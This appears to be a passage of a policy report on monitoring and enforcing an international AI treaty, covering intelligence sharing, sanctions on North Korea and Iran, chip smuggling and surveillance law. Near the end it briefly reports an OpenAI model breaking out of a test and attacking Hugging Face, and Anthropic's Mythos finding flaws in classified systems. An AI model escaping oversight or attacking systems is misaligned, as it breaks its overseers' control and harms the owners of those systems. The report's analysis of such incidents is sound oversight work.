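A body that collects no intelligence of its own learns only what states choose to tell it, while one that does collect may end up working for its strongest member. UNSCOM had both problems. It carried its own scanners but could not decode the traffic, so it had to hand over the recordings and hope to get full transcripts back. An AI monitoring body with antennas and cable taps would need its own code-breakers and translators, or its collection would feed whichever national agency lent them, most likely an American one.

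Relying on members' intelligence has a better record than the failures suggest. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, describes sharing intelligence as risky for both sides but critical to checking arms agreements. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that governments often want to reveal a violation but fear exposing how they learned of it, and that an international body can help by keeping the intelligence secret. They studied all known cases of nuclear proliferation and found that governments shared more intelligence once the IAEA became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. But this secrecy also gives the states that supply the intelligence a quiet influence over whom the agency investigates.

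The most successful safeguard against false intelligence has been evidence that inspectors collect themselves. Blix wanted intelligence from several sources because some of it would be disinformation, and he also stressed the need to assess it critically. Plutonium waste in North Korea and uranium particles in Tehran let the IAEA check what governments had told it. AI offers less to sample, because a developer who deletes the logs and moves the chips may leave nothing in the building that shows what they computed. A tip about a training run would therefore be useful only if inspectors arrived while the machines were still there. MIRI's draft treaty gives an accused government five days to answer a complaint, which might be long enough to clear the building.

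The hardware checks that other AI proposals favour carry the same risk as the camera relays. Devices that read the traffic between chips would sit inside the world's most valuable data centres, and whoever built or repaired them could hide something in them. Ekeus expected Iraqi technicians to find anything hidden in the relays. If Gellman's account is right, they did not, so letting the host examine the equipment is not enough. Engineers from rival states could build each device together from a published design, and the body's own staff could maintain it, as UNMOVIC planned to do.

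Iran's complaint would apply even if the inspectors were honest. MIRI's draft would give the United States and China the locations of every state's declared chips, and it would also permit attacks on chips. A government that had watched the bombing of Natanz and Fordow might therefore see its declaration as a list of targets.

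## Enforcement through sanctions: North Korea, Iran and AI chips

Governments usually punish a state for breaking an agreement by refusing to sell it goods, freezing its officials' money and penalizing the companies that help it, and rarely by bombing it. Supporters of the proposed body want its findings to trigger these penalties. The sanctions on North Korea and Iran, and the American controls on AI chips, show how governments use intelligence to impose penalties and what obstacles they face.

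### From a tip to a blocked payment

Suppose an agency intercepts a call suggesting that a trading company in a third country is buying AI servers for a banned project. Five more things have to happen before the company faces a penalty.

1. Analysts check the call against shipping records, company registers and satellite images until they can make a finding.
2. They publish the finding or send it privately to governments.
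3. A government, or a committee of governments, decides whether the company broke the rules.
4. Officials put the company, its directors and perhaps its ships on a sanctions list, with enough detail for a bank clerk to recognise them.
5. Banks block the company's payments, and customs officers stop its goods.

A case can fail at any of these steps. If agencies suspected one cheat in four, and each later step succeeded four times in five, only about a third of the suspects, or one cheat in twelve, would face a penalty. To deter cheating, the penalty would then have to be about twelve times the gain, compared with four times in the earlier example, where every detected cheat was penalized. The figures are invented, but they show why a body that only improved detection might deter very little.

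Intelligence helps a sanctions investigation most at the start and causes the most trouble when the findings are published. A former coordinator of the UN experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea describes their method in 38 North's *Imagining a Future for the DPRK Panel of Experts Monitoring Regime* (2024). Governments gave the experts intelligence that had been "sanitized" to hide how it was obtained. The experts used it as a lead and published only what they could corroborate, for example from a ship's movements or a company record.

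When a government's only evidence is secret intelligence, it has to expose its source, drop the case or punish someone without showing why. European courts have resisted punishment based on secret evidence. The UN listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the freeze because nobody had told him what the evidence was, and in 2013 it found that the authorities had produced none to support the accusations. A Chinese cloud company that lost its European customers because of an AI monitoring body's intercepts could bring a similar case.

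### North Korea: from a UN panel to a coalition

The UN Security Council created its Panel of Experts on North Korea in 2009. The panel reported twice a year to a committee of all 15 Council members, and its experts included Americans, South Koreans, Chinese and Russians. The panel could publish only what every expert agreed to, so Russian and Chinese experts could remove whole investigations. The committee also needed every member's agreement to act, and according to the former coordinator, it took no concrete action on the panel's enforcement advice after 2017.

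The blocked reports also made governments less willing to share information with the panel, because they saw that Russian and Chinese experts were preventing the best material they supplied from being published. An AI monitoring body that gave every member a veto over its reports could lose information in the same way.

Yet banks, insurers and companies' compliance departments acted on the names, ships and account numbers in the panel's reports without needing a committee's approval, and often without publicity. An AI body could likewise publish the names of front companies and the serial numbers of diverted chips, since a bank or cloud provider can drop a customer without a UN vote.

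Russia vetoed the panel's renewal on 28 March 2024 and its mandate ended on 30 April, according to the organisation Security Council Report. By then Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, which the panel would have had to report. Moscow complained that the panel relied on Western information. The panel's former coordinator concedes this but says its experts corroborated the information themselves and repeatedly asked Russia and China for theirs, which neither ever offered.

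In October 2024 eleven states set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) outside the UN to continue the work. Its members are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It is the closest working model for a coalition that monitors a rival and ties its findings to sanctions.

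| | UN Panel of Experts | MSMT |
|---|---|---|
| Who belonged? | Experts from a fixed group of states, including China and Russia | Eleven allied states |
| Where did the information come from? | Governments' intelligence, which the experts corroborated, and their own research | Participating governments and open sources |
| Could Russia or China block a report? | Yes | No |
| Who could impose penalties? | The UN committee, by consensus | Each government, under its own laws |

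The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and its second, in October 2025, covered cyberattacks and IT workers. The latest, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), examines North Koreans working abroad. In 2017 the Security Council banned member states from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory and gave the states until 2019 to send the workers home. The team estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 are still abroad, in at least 17 countries. Their work earned the North Korean government $450 million to $800 million in 2025.

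The high end of the workforce estimate is almost three times the low end. That hardly matters for a rule that bans all such work, because any number above zero is a breach. But if an estimate of training compute ran from half the permitted limit to one and a half times the limit, it would not show whether the limit had been exceeded.

Before publishing, the team warned 35 countries that North Korean workers were or had been on their territory, and it published the replies that contained new information. The old panel also let the accused respond, though its former coordinator recalls no helpful answer in two years. Early warning is fair to governments that did not know about the workers, but in an AI case it would carry the same risk as the five-day reply period in MIRI's draft.

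The team relies on its members to impose penalties. In October 2026 the EU listed North Korean and Russian targets for supporting Pyongyang's weapons programmes, in a package covering 1,569 people and organisations, most of them in Russia's arms industry (Reddy, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*, 2026). Later that month the eleven states and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers. North Korea called their statement a "strategic failure" and said pressure would not change its position as a nuclear state (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

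Nearly all the North Korean workers are in China (20,000 to 70,000) and Russia (15,000 to 30,000). The team says the Russian government disguises some of the workers there as students and that some build military drones. The Lowy Institute's *Monitoring without mandate* (2025) points out that domestic authorities are unlikely to punish violations that their own governments arranged. Western sanctions can affect a Chinese or Russian company only if it needs Western banks or customers, so they may not deter one that deals in other currencies.

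38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) also expected some coalition members to soften reports on Chinese companies for fear of trade retaliation. It argued that excluding Russia and China was a loss, because their experts' challenges to the old panel's claims, though inconvenient, had given the final text more authority. Neutral governments can now dismiss the findings as Western politics, though the article expected multinational companies to take them more seriously than those governments would. In their statement on the September 2026 report, the eleven member states themselves asked the Security Council to restore the old panel.

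### Iran: sanctions that no veto could stop

A treaty between rival states needs a way to punish a member, or a member's ally, without that member's consent. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included one. Iran accepted limits and inspections, and in return the Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to reimpose them. The negotiators therefore agreed that if a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the Council would vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so that a single veto would restore them.

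Under this "snapback" rule, any party to the deal could notify the Council that another party had seriously failed to keep its commitments. The old sanctions then returned automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief. Sedehi (2026) calls this a reverse veto in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, because a permanent member could use its veto to bring sanctions back but not to prevent their return.

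Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, while nine members voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so it failed without a veto. The sanctions returned eight days after the vote.

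Russia, China and Iran refused to recognise the restored sanctions. They argued that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, which by Sedehi's account could have taken about 50 days, and had failed to deliver the trade Iran was promised. In their view, the Council's resolution expired in October 2025 and the sanctions ended with it. The argument about procedure was awkward for the Europeans because they had used the same procedure against Iran when it cut back its commitments after the United States left the deal in 2018.

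The dispute has left no one at the UN to enforce the sanctions. The responsible committee decides by consensus, even on its agenda, and did not meet once in the year after the Council re-established it, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Russia and China rejected all eight experts whom the UN Secretariat proposed for a monitoring panel. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

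Washington said the panel would have exposed banned defence cooperation between Iran and its partners (The National, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*, 2026). Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. Two weeks after the veto, the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor them (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026), much as it had after the North Korean panel closed.

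Snapback therefore made it possible to reimpose sanctions over a veto, but it did not ensure that countries would enforce them. MIRI's draft treaty would fail at the decision stage, because either the United States or China could block any finding against itself. If the treaty adopted the reverse veto, a complaint would start the penalty, and both governments would have to agree to stop it.

But a reverse veto makes accusations very powerful. Britain's representative told the Council that the rule required only a notification. If alarms were as unreliable as in the earlier satellite example, a treaty that let any member start chip sanctions after a single alarm would mostly punish innocent states. Requiring a second, unrelated source first would be safer, but someone would still have to judge whether it confirmed the complaint, and the accused state would try to control who made that judgment.

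### AI chips: sanctions before a treaty

The United States already uses trade restrictions to limit other countries' AI development, without any treaty or finding of a breach. Since October 2022 its Commerce Department has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. Officials enforce the rules through sellers' checks on their customers, visits to see whether equipment is where the buyer said it would be, and criminal prosecution.

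Prosecutors allege large-scale smuggling of AI chips to China. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer with illegally sending China at least $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that they allegedly used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. Inspectors under an AI treaty would face the same trick, so they would need to read serial numbers and run the chips instead of counting machines. In a separate case, Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company and accused him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers.

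Enforcement can be slow, as in the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The US Commerce Department's monitoring systems detected signs of chip diversion in 2024. Its investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, they inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's police, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list. The US government confirmed a criminal investigation only in November 2026 and had not yet announced charges in the case, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. By then, it had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations.

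An investigation published in October 2025 alleged that Megaspeed had helped move about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* also cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the parent went on Nvidia's list. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission, and Megaspeed says it obeys all laws. If the allegations are right, the chips kept moving because listing a company does not stop the people behind it from using another one.

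In the Megaspeed case, at least 22 months passed between the first suspicion and the confirmed criminal investigation. In Gan's model of a pause, a follower that cheats needs only 12 months to overtake the leader. Prosecutors have to prove a crime, which takes longer than suspending sales, but the case was easy in other respects because the seller was American and the host government helped.

A Chinese company can use restricted chips without smuggling them by renting them in a data centre abroad. The Commerce Department restricted this on 19 November 2026 with a rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know it will provide companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, with more than a set amount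 of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

Officials chose that limit for American purposes, and it would be too loose for MIRI's treaty. At the speed the treaty assumes, 750 chips would reach its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days. The rule also exempts systems that only recommend products or content, so someone has to check that the rented chips are used for recommendations and not to train a general model.

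The rule also puts pressure on third countries. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the recipient has an American parent company. Officials will consider how well a country's controls work and how closely it cooperates with Washington when deciding whether to grant one. The Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Small states that host data centres therefore have a strong reason to police them, though they had no say in the rule.

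The United States can cut off access to AI models as well as chips. In June 2026 an American order barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. This kind of penalty works faster than a chip ban, because a company can close accounts for a model on its own servers within hours, while chips already delivered keep running after sales stop. It also affects allies if it applies to all foreigners. Its weakness is that users can switch to other models, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are only six to seven months behind.

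Other governments could not easily copy these measures, because they depend on American companies leading the field. Washington can already use them to punish small states, so the proposed body is needed less for punishment than for showing those states that the evidence was fair.

### How often sanctions work

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues. The 2007 edition of their *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* counts 70 of 204 cases since the First World War as successes, or 34 percent. It scores each case from one to four on how far the target did what the sanctioning state wanted, and from one to four on how much the sanctions contributed. A case is a success if the two scores multiply to at least nine, so a partial concession that sanctions helped to bring about (three times three) is enough.

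Robert Pape, a political scientist, used a stricter test in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). He counted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and had no more convincing reason to concede. An earlier edition of the book had counted 40 successes in 115 cases. Pape accepted five of them, which lowers the success rate to about 4 percent. He judged that force had settled 18 of the others, that the target had never made the concession in eight, that six weren't really economic sanctions, and that three were unclear.

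Much of the disagreement is about whether sanctions or military pressure deserve the credit when a government gives in after facing both. The higher figure is the better guide for a treaty like MIRI's, which allows force if sanctions fail, because the combination is what has to work. Pape's figure is more relevant to a body that can only impose sanctions.

The size of the demand also matters. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in about half the cases where the sanctioning state wanted a modest policy change, and in about 30 percent of those where it wanted a major one. Opening one data centre to inspectors might count as a modest change, but giving up a project that a government's leaders expect to decide the balance of power would not.

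Both counts largely leave out deterrence, which is the main purpose of a treaty penalty. When a government keeps an agreement because it fears sanctions, nobody has a reason to impose them, so the case seldom appears in the data. The figures probably understate how much a credible threat achieves. They are better evidence of what happens once a determined state has decided to cheat.

### A small state, China and the United States

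Sanctions would probably work best against a small state that imports all its chips. Its data centres need replacement parts, its companies need foreign banks, and its government has little to gain from protecting one firm. A public finding that included names banks could check might be enough to make the government act against the firm. But a ban on new chips wouldn't remove the ones the state already has, so sanctions would punish a quick breach without preventing it.

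The threat of a chip ban deters China less because Washington has already imposed much of that penalty as part of the two countries' ordinary rivalry. A treaty could restore the threat by giving China legal access to supervised chips, with a snapback rule under which it would lose that access after a breach. However, the United States has so far kept chip controls out of the talks, and chips already delivered under such a deal would stay in China after a breach. Progress in Chinese chipmaking also weakens the threat each year.

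China can also retaliate. If members of a team that only publishes reports on North Korean workers worry about Beijing's reaction, a body that had to cut trade with China would find it even harder to keep its members together.

It would be hard to find anyone to impose sanctions on the United States. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could do real damage by withholding ASML's lithography machines, TSMC's chips or Korean memory, but all three rely on American military protection. Financial sanctions would be even weaker, because banks around the world obey sanctions lists largely to keep their access to the American financial system, and other countries can't use that threat against the United States.

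An American company might be easier to punish than the American government. Super Micro's shares fell 20 percent when the smuggling charges became public, though the company was not charged. If a credible international body reported that a laboratory in California had broken the training limit, investors, insurers and foreign customers might react before any government did. They would want evidence, however, and the body could not publish its intercepts.

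Between the two leading powers, the most credible penalty is the one in Gan's model, in which the injured party restarts its own programme. This requires no sanctions committee, cooperation from banks or list of sanctioned entities. A government could announce it the day it learned of the breach, but doing so would end the agreement.

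## Privacy, trade secrets and misuse of a shared spying body

A body whose reports could lead to the closure of a company's bank accounts would have power over people who might never see the evidence against them. Its files would hold the messages of many people who had done nothing wrong, along with the secrets of some of the world's most valuable firms. Spy agencies and police organisations have faced these problems, and most of the safeguards now available were created in response to scandals.

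### Private messages

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a large number of secret documents. The documents described the American programmes PRISM, which obtained foreigners' messages from internet companies, and Upstream, which searched the traffic on internet cables. They also showed that Britain's GCHQ practised bulk interception, collecting large volumes of communications first and searching them afterwards instead of targeting named people.

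In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case brought by rights groups and journalists, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that governments may use bulk interception to look for threats, but found that Britain's system violated the rights to privacy and free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights. A minister approved the warrants, rather than someone independent of the government, as the court required. Warrant applications did not describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use, and nobody had to approve a search for a particular person in advance.

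The judges divided bulk interception into four stages. The intrusion grows from one to the next, and so does the need for safeguards.

| What the agency does | What the court requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Intercepts traffic and stores it | An independent body approves the operation beforehand, knowing its purpose and the cables or routes involved |
| 2. Runs search terms over the store | The approval names the categories of search term. A term tied to one person, such as an e-mail address, also needs a recorded justification and internal approval |
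| 3. Has analysts read what matched | Safeguards are at their strictest. A judge or similar independent body must approve keeping and reading confidential journalistic material |
| 4. Keeps, uses or shares the results | The law limits how long the agency keeps material, says when it must destroy it, and sets conditions for passing it on |

An independent authority must supervise every stage. Anyone who suspects interception must be able to complain, even without being told they were a target, to an independent body that can order an agency to stop and to destroy what it holds. The judges wanted the same safeguards for records of who contacted whom, which in bulk can reveal a person's friends, movements and habits. Britain had meanwhile replaced the old law with the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, under which a senior judge must also approve a minister's warrant (Voorhoof, 2021, *Big Brother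 Watch v United Kingdom*).

A British tribunal had already confirmed that GCHQ intercepted and kept messages from at least two of the organisations that sued. A lower panel of the Strasbourg court saw no reason to think that GCHQ was interested in the groups themselves, which may have been in touch with someone the agency was interested in. A body monitoring AI development would catch bystanders the same way, since an engineer at a suspect laboratory also writes to doctors, relatives and journalists. If the body searched 100 million messages a day, analysts would read 1,000 innocent messages a day even if the search terms wrongly matched only one in 100,000.

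### Sending intercepts abroad and receiving them

The fourth stage matters most for a pooled system, because the court's conditions cover transfers to "foreign States or international organisations". The sending state must have collected the material lawfully, and its law must set out when it may share it. The recipient must store the material securely and restrict who else gets it, and the transfers must be subject to independent oversight. The recipient does not need protections as good as the sender's, so Britain or France could lawfully send intercepts to an AI monitoring body that had proper rules. The unfiltered sharing in MIRI's draft treaty would make lawful transfers harder.

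The judges also ruled that a government may not ask a foreign agency for messages it could not lawfully intercept itself. Requests need a basis in published law, and the material received must get much the same protection as the state's own intercepts. The court found that Britain met these requirements. Four judges disagreed on that point alone in Lemmens, Vehabović and colleagues (2021), *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion*. Their objection was reasonable, because a minister approved Britain's requests to foreign agencies, just as a minister had approved the bulk warrants that the court condemned.

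The European Court of Human Rights could not hear a case against the proposed body if the body had not joined the European Convention on Human Rights. If the body itself intercepted messages and gave them to its European members, the court would judge those members mainly on how they requested and handled the material. The Convention does not bind the United States or China.

### American surveillance law in 2026

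Much of the material in any allied pool would come from American agencies, so American law would determine how much protection many people had. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets those agencies require American telephone, e-mail and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each person. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 material.

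Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a special court approved the programme for a year in March, and that existing orders stay valid until they run out. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has testified that the lapse caused no substantial fall in collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that the orders will run out on 17 March 2027. After that, agencies would generally have to convince a judge that each target was probably a foreign power or its agent, a test that an engineer at a private laboratory might not meet.

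The administration wants Congress to renew the section before Democrats take control in January. According to Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026), 80 civil rights groups have urged the Democrats to curb surveillance instead. Much of the argument is about how the agencies use messages after collecting them. They also collect messages that Americans send to targets, and the FBI can search the collected messages for Americans without a warrant. By the FBI's own count, such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

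Even those figures may be too low. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes press reports of an unpublished 2026 ruling in which the surveillance court criticised agencies for using filtering tools to retrieve Americans' messages without logging this as a search.

A warrant rule would protect only Americans. National surveillance laws often protect a country's own residents better than foreigners, and when many agencies pool their intercepts, everyone is a foreigner to most of those agencies.

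Supervision can disappear quickly, as happened with the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-seat body that reviews counter-terrorism programmes. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed Democratic members without giving a cause, which left one member and no quorum (Midpage, *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties*, 2025). Two of them sued and won in May, but on 1 July the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). Their lawyer was still arguing the case there in November 2026 (Mathur-Ashton, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*, 2026).

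The Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision widened the president's power to remove officials, according to Scripps News' *Trump removes remaining members of the federal Election Assistance Commission*. Hunton's *EDPB Calls for Review of EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2026) reports that in July the joint board of Europe's data protection authorities asked the European Commission whether the decision undermines the agreement under which companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. That agreement relies partly on an American regulator whose members the president could once remove only for specified reasons. A treaty body that left supervision to its members' national watchdogs would rely on similar assurances of their independence.

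### Trade secrets and ECHELON

An agency that monitors companies also learns information that would be valuable to their competitors. The European Parliament investigated this problem in 2000 and 2001, after press reports about ECHELON, a network of Five Eyes stations that intercepted satellite communications. A committee report by the German member Gerhard Schmid concluded that such a system existed, that it collected private and commercial messages, and that it probably could not do everything the press had claimed.

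James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, had already defended the practice in the Wall Street Journal in March 2000, writing that the United States spied on European companies because they paid bribes to win contracts. The American and British governments denied passing secrets to their own firms, and the Parliament treated such sharing as a risk, not a proven practice. It asked Britain and Germany to allow American interception from their territory only if it respected the European Convention on Human Rights, and it urged companies and citizens to encrypt their messages. The Parliament passed its resolution on 5 September 2001. After the attacks on New York and Washington six days later, governments turned to expanding surveillance.

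Encryption proved the more durable safeguard because users could adopt it without waiting for governments. When an American grand jury demanded an account holder's records from the messaging service Signal in October 2026, Signal could supply only the dates when the user opened the account and last connected. Encryption would also protect a laboratory that carefully hid a forbidden project, while honest firms using ordinary e-mail would remain exposed to surveillance.

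Woolsey's defence also shows why good intentions would not solve the problem for AI. Analysts have to read a bid to tell a bribe from a discount. Similarly, to decide whether a training run breaks a limit like MIRI's, they would have to know how many chips it uses, for how long and probably with what code. A competitor would want the same information. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a laboratory that learned a year's worth of its rival's improvements would gain as much as if it had tripled its chips. Staff could also profit personally by buying shares in a company after reading about its next model.

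The body could start from the Five Eyes' old ban on commercial use of intercepts, but it would also need to bar its staff from trading AI shares and from joining an AI company soon after leaving. These rules would not stop a government from passing secrets to its own laboratories on national security grounds.

### Members who misuse a shared system

One member can turn a shared system against its own critics, as has happened at Interpol, through which police forces in 196 countries exchange information. At a member's request, Interpol can issue a "red notice", which asks police everywhere to find and provisionally arrest a wanted person. Its constitution forbids any political, military, religious or racial activity, but governments have still used notices to pursue dissidents. In November 2018, Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain and was living in Australia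 as a refugee, on a notice that Bahrain had requested. Interpol withdrew it within days because its rules forbid notices against refugees at the request of the country they fled, but Thailand held him until February 2019.

People can complain to the independent Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files, ask it what Interpol holds about them and request deletion. Its decisions have been binding on Interpol since 2017. But the country that supplied the information can restrict what the person learns, and national police databases may still hold copies after Interpol has deleted its own.

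A government could misuse an AI monitoring body in much the same way, by reporting that an exiled critic's software company was running a covert project. The other members might then intercept the company's messages and pass on what they found. Al-Araibi knew something was wrong when police arrested him, but the exile would probably never find out about the surveillance. The body would therefore have to test the accusation before it searched. It could require evidence from a source other than the accuser, such as records of chip purchases, and keep the results from the government that made the report.

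### Keeping the mandate narrow

Agencies find new uses for information once they have it. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* describes a letter in which more than two dozen advocacy groups said Section 702 had been used to spy on protesters on the left and right, 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress. The groups were campaigning against renewal, but the FBI's own figures show how often it searched foreign intelligence for information about Americans.

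The blogger unifixion, in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, argues that the more urgently a problem calls for a global agency, the narrower that agency's mandate should be. If activists used the nuclear inspectorate to promote feminism or gay rights in Iran or Kazakhstan, for example, it would lose its credibility there, and Iran would become a nuclear power without becoming feminist. The essay accepts that MIRI's proposed monitoring agency may be necessary, provided its mandate is also narrow.

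This argument explains well why governments would agree to join, but it is less reassuring about mission creep inside the agency, because Section 702 also has a narrow mandate on paper. Congress wrote it to target foreigners abroad, and the trouble began when officials searched the collected communications for other people. A narrow mandate therefore has to restrict how intercepts are searched and used, as well as who is targeted. The strictest version would forbid any use of the body's intercepts except to prove a breach of the AI agreement. But analysts who came across a plan for a bombing could hardly keep quiet, and once the rules made an exception for that, members would propose others.

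The agreement's scope could also widen. The body might begin by looking for data centres with 10,000 chips, but if better algorithms made small clusters dangerous, it would have good reason to monitor university groups with a few dozen chips. Its members should have to vote openly on each expansion.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes how secrecy makes it hard to reverse the expansion of intelligence agencies' role. Once important information about AI is classified, the agencies can argue that only they have the knowledge and security clearances to act on it, and outsiders cannot check this claim. Leicht proposes that the United States build up outside evaluators and keep civilian agencies involved. After an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the Hugging Face platform, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research examined the incident, and many people trusted them more than they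 would have trusted a spy agency. An international body would find it harder to admit such outsiders, because every government that supplied material would have to agree.

### Who could hear a complaint

If the body wrongly linked a Dutch engineer to a covert project and she lost her job, she might be unable to sue it in a Dutch court, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. This immunity is meant to stop host countries from controlling them through their judges. In *Waite and Kennedy* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights let Germany grant it to the European Space Agency, partly because the workers who had sued could complain to the agency's own appeals board. In 2013, the court also accepted the Dutch courts' refusal to hear a case against the United Nations by relatives of men murdered at Srebrenica, even though the relatives had no other court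 to go to.

American courts have reached similar results. In 2022 an appeals court in New York held that Interpol was immune from a lawsuit by the businessman Oussama El Omari over a notice that followed his conviction in the United Arab Emirates. The Supreme Court had narrowed organisations' immunity in 2019, but mainly for commercial activities, and intercepting messages under a treaty is very unlikely to count as commercial.

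The engineer might do better to sue a government that acted on the body's report. Yassin Kadi sued and overturned the EU's freeze on his assets, though the ruling left in place the UN listing that the freeze was based on. This route requires a visible act by a government with independent courts, so it would not help her if analysts had only read her messages for a year.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal is a better model. It takes complaints from people who only suspect interception, and it can examine an agency's secret internal rules as well as the published ones. GCHQ's arrangements for requesting American intercepts became public only because rights groups complained to the tribunal. A treaty could create a similar tribunal with the power to order deletion and compensation. The member states would have to include it from the start, since no national court could impose it on them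 later.

### A store worth breaking into

Snowden's documents included many of GCHQ's secrets, because the NSA had access to them. An insider in one country could therefore expose a partner's methods, and each new member of a shared body adds insiders. If each country had a 2 percent chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 10 percent with five members and 45 percent with 30. The 2 percent figure is invented, but leaks are likely in a large spying body for the same reason that whistleblowers are likely in a large covert project.

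Outsiders are a growing threat too. On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems ...", and attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The Economist reported the statement three days later. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached almost all NSA classified systems* then described the systems as the NSA's own, although Warner had referred to classified systems in general. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, no agency had publicly confirmed the statement.

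Later that month an anonymous American official gave the Associated Press a milder account, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run the test together, and that the model had found certain weaknesses within hours but could not necessarily have exploited them in that time. The official did not say how many systems were involved, and the NSA declined to comment. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the model quickly found flaws in highly secure systems, but does not show whether it could have taken anything.

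Even the milder account implies that a shared store would be at risk. The United States spends more on protecting secrets than a new international organisation could, and the companies the body monitored would own some of the best hacking tools in the world. The body would want similar tools for its own defence, but it could suddenly lose access to them. Washington's decision that June to bar foreigners from Anthropic's best models surprised even the other Five Eyes governments.

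### How well the proposed remedies would work

The simplest remedy is targeted collection, in which the body would intercept only named suspects. This would spare many bystanders, though programmes called targeted are not always so narrow. The British government called Upstream targeted, but the Strasbourg judges observed that it applied search terms to everything flowing over certain cables, much as GCHQ did. An agency can also have very many targets, as the figure for Section 702 shows. The main drawback of targeting is that it finds only people whom somebody already suspects. This matters less if the body identifies suspects from satellite images and sales records and uses interception only to follow up.

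Monitoring chips would protect privacy better than monitoring people, because serial numbers and power readings don't contain private messages. This data can still reveal a company's plans, and monitoring chips would miss research that needs few of them. The body might reasonably start with chips and require a special vote before intercepting anyone's communications.

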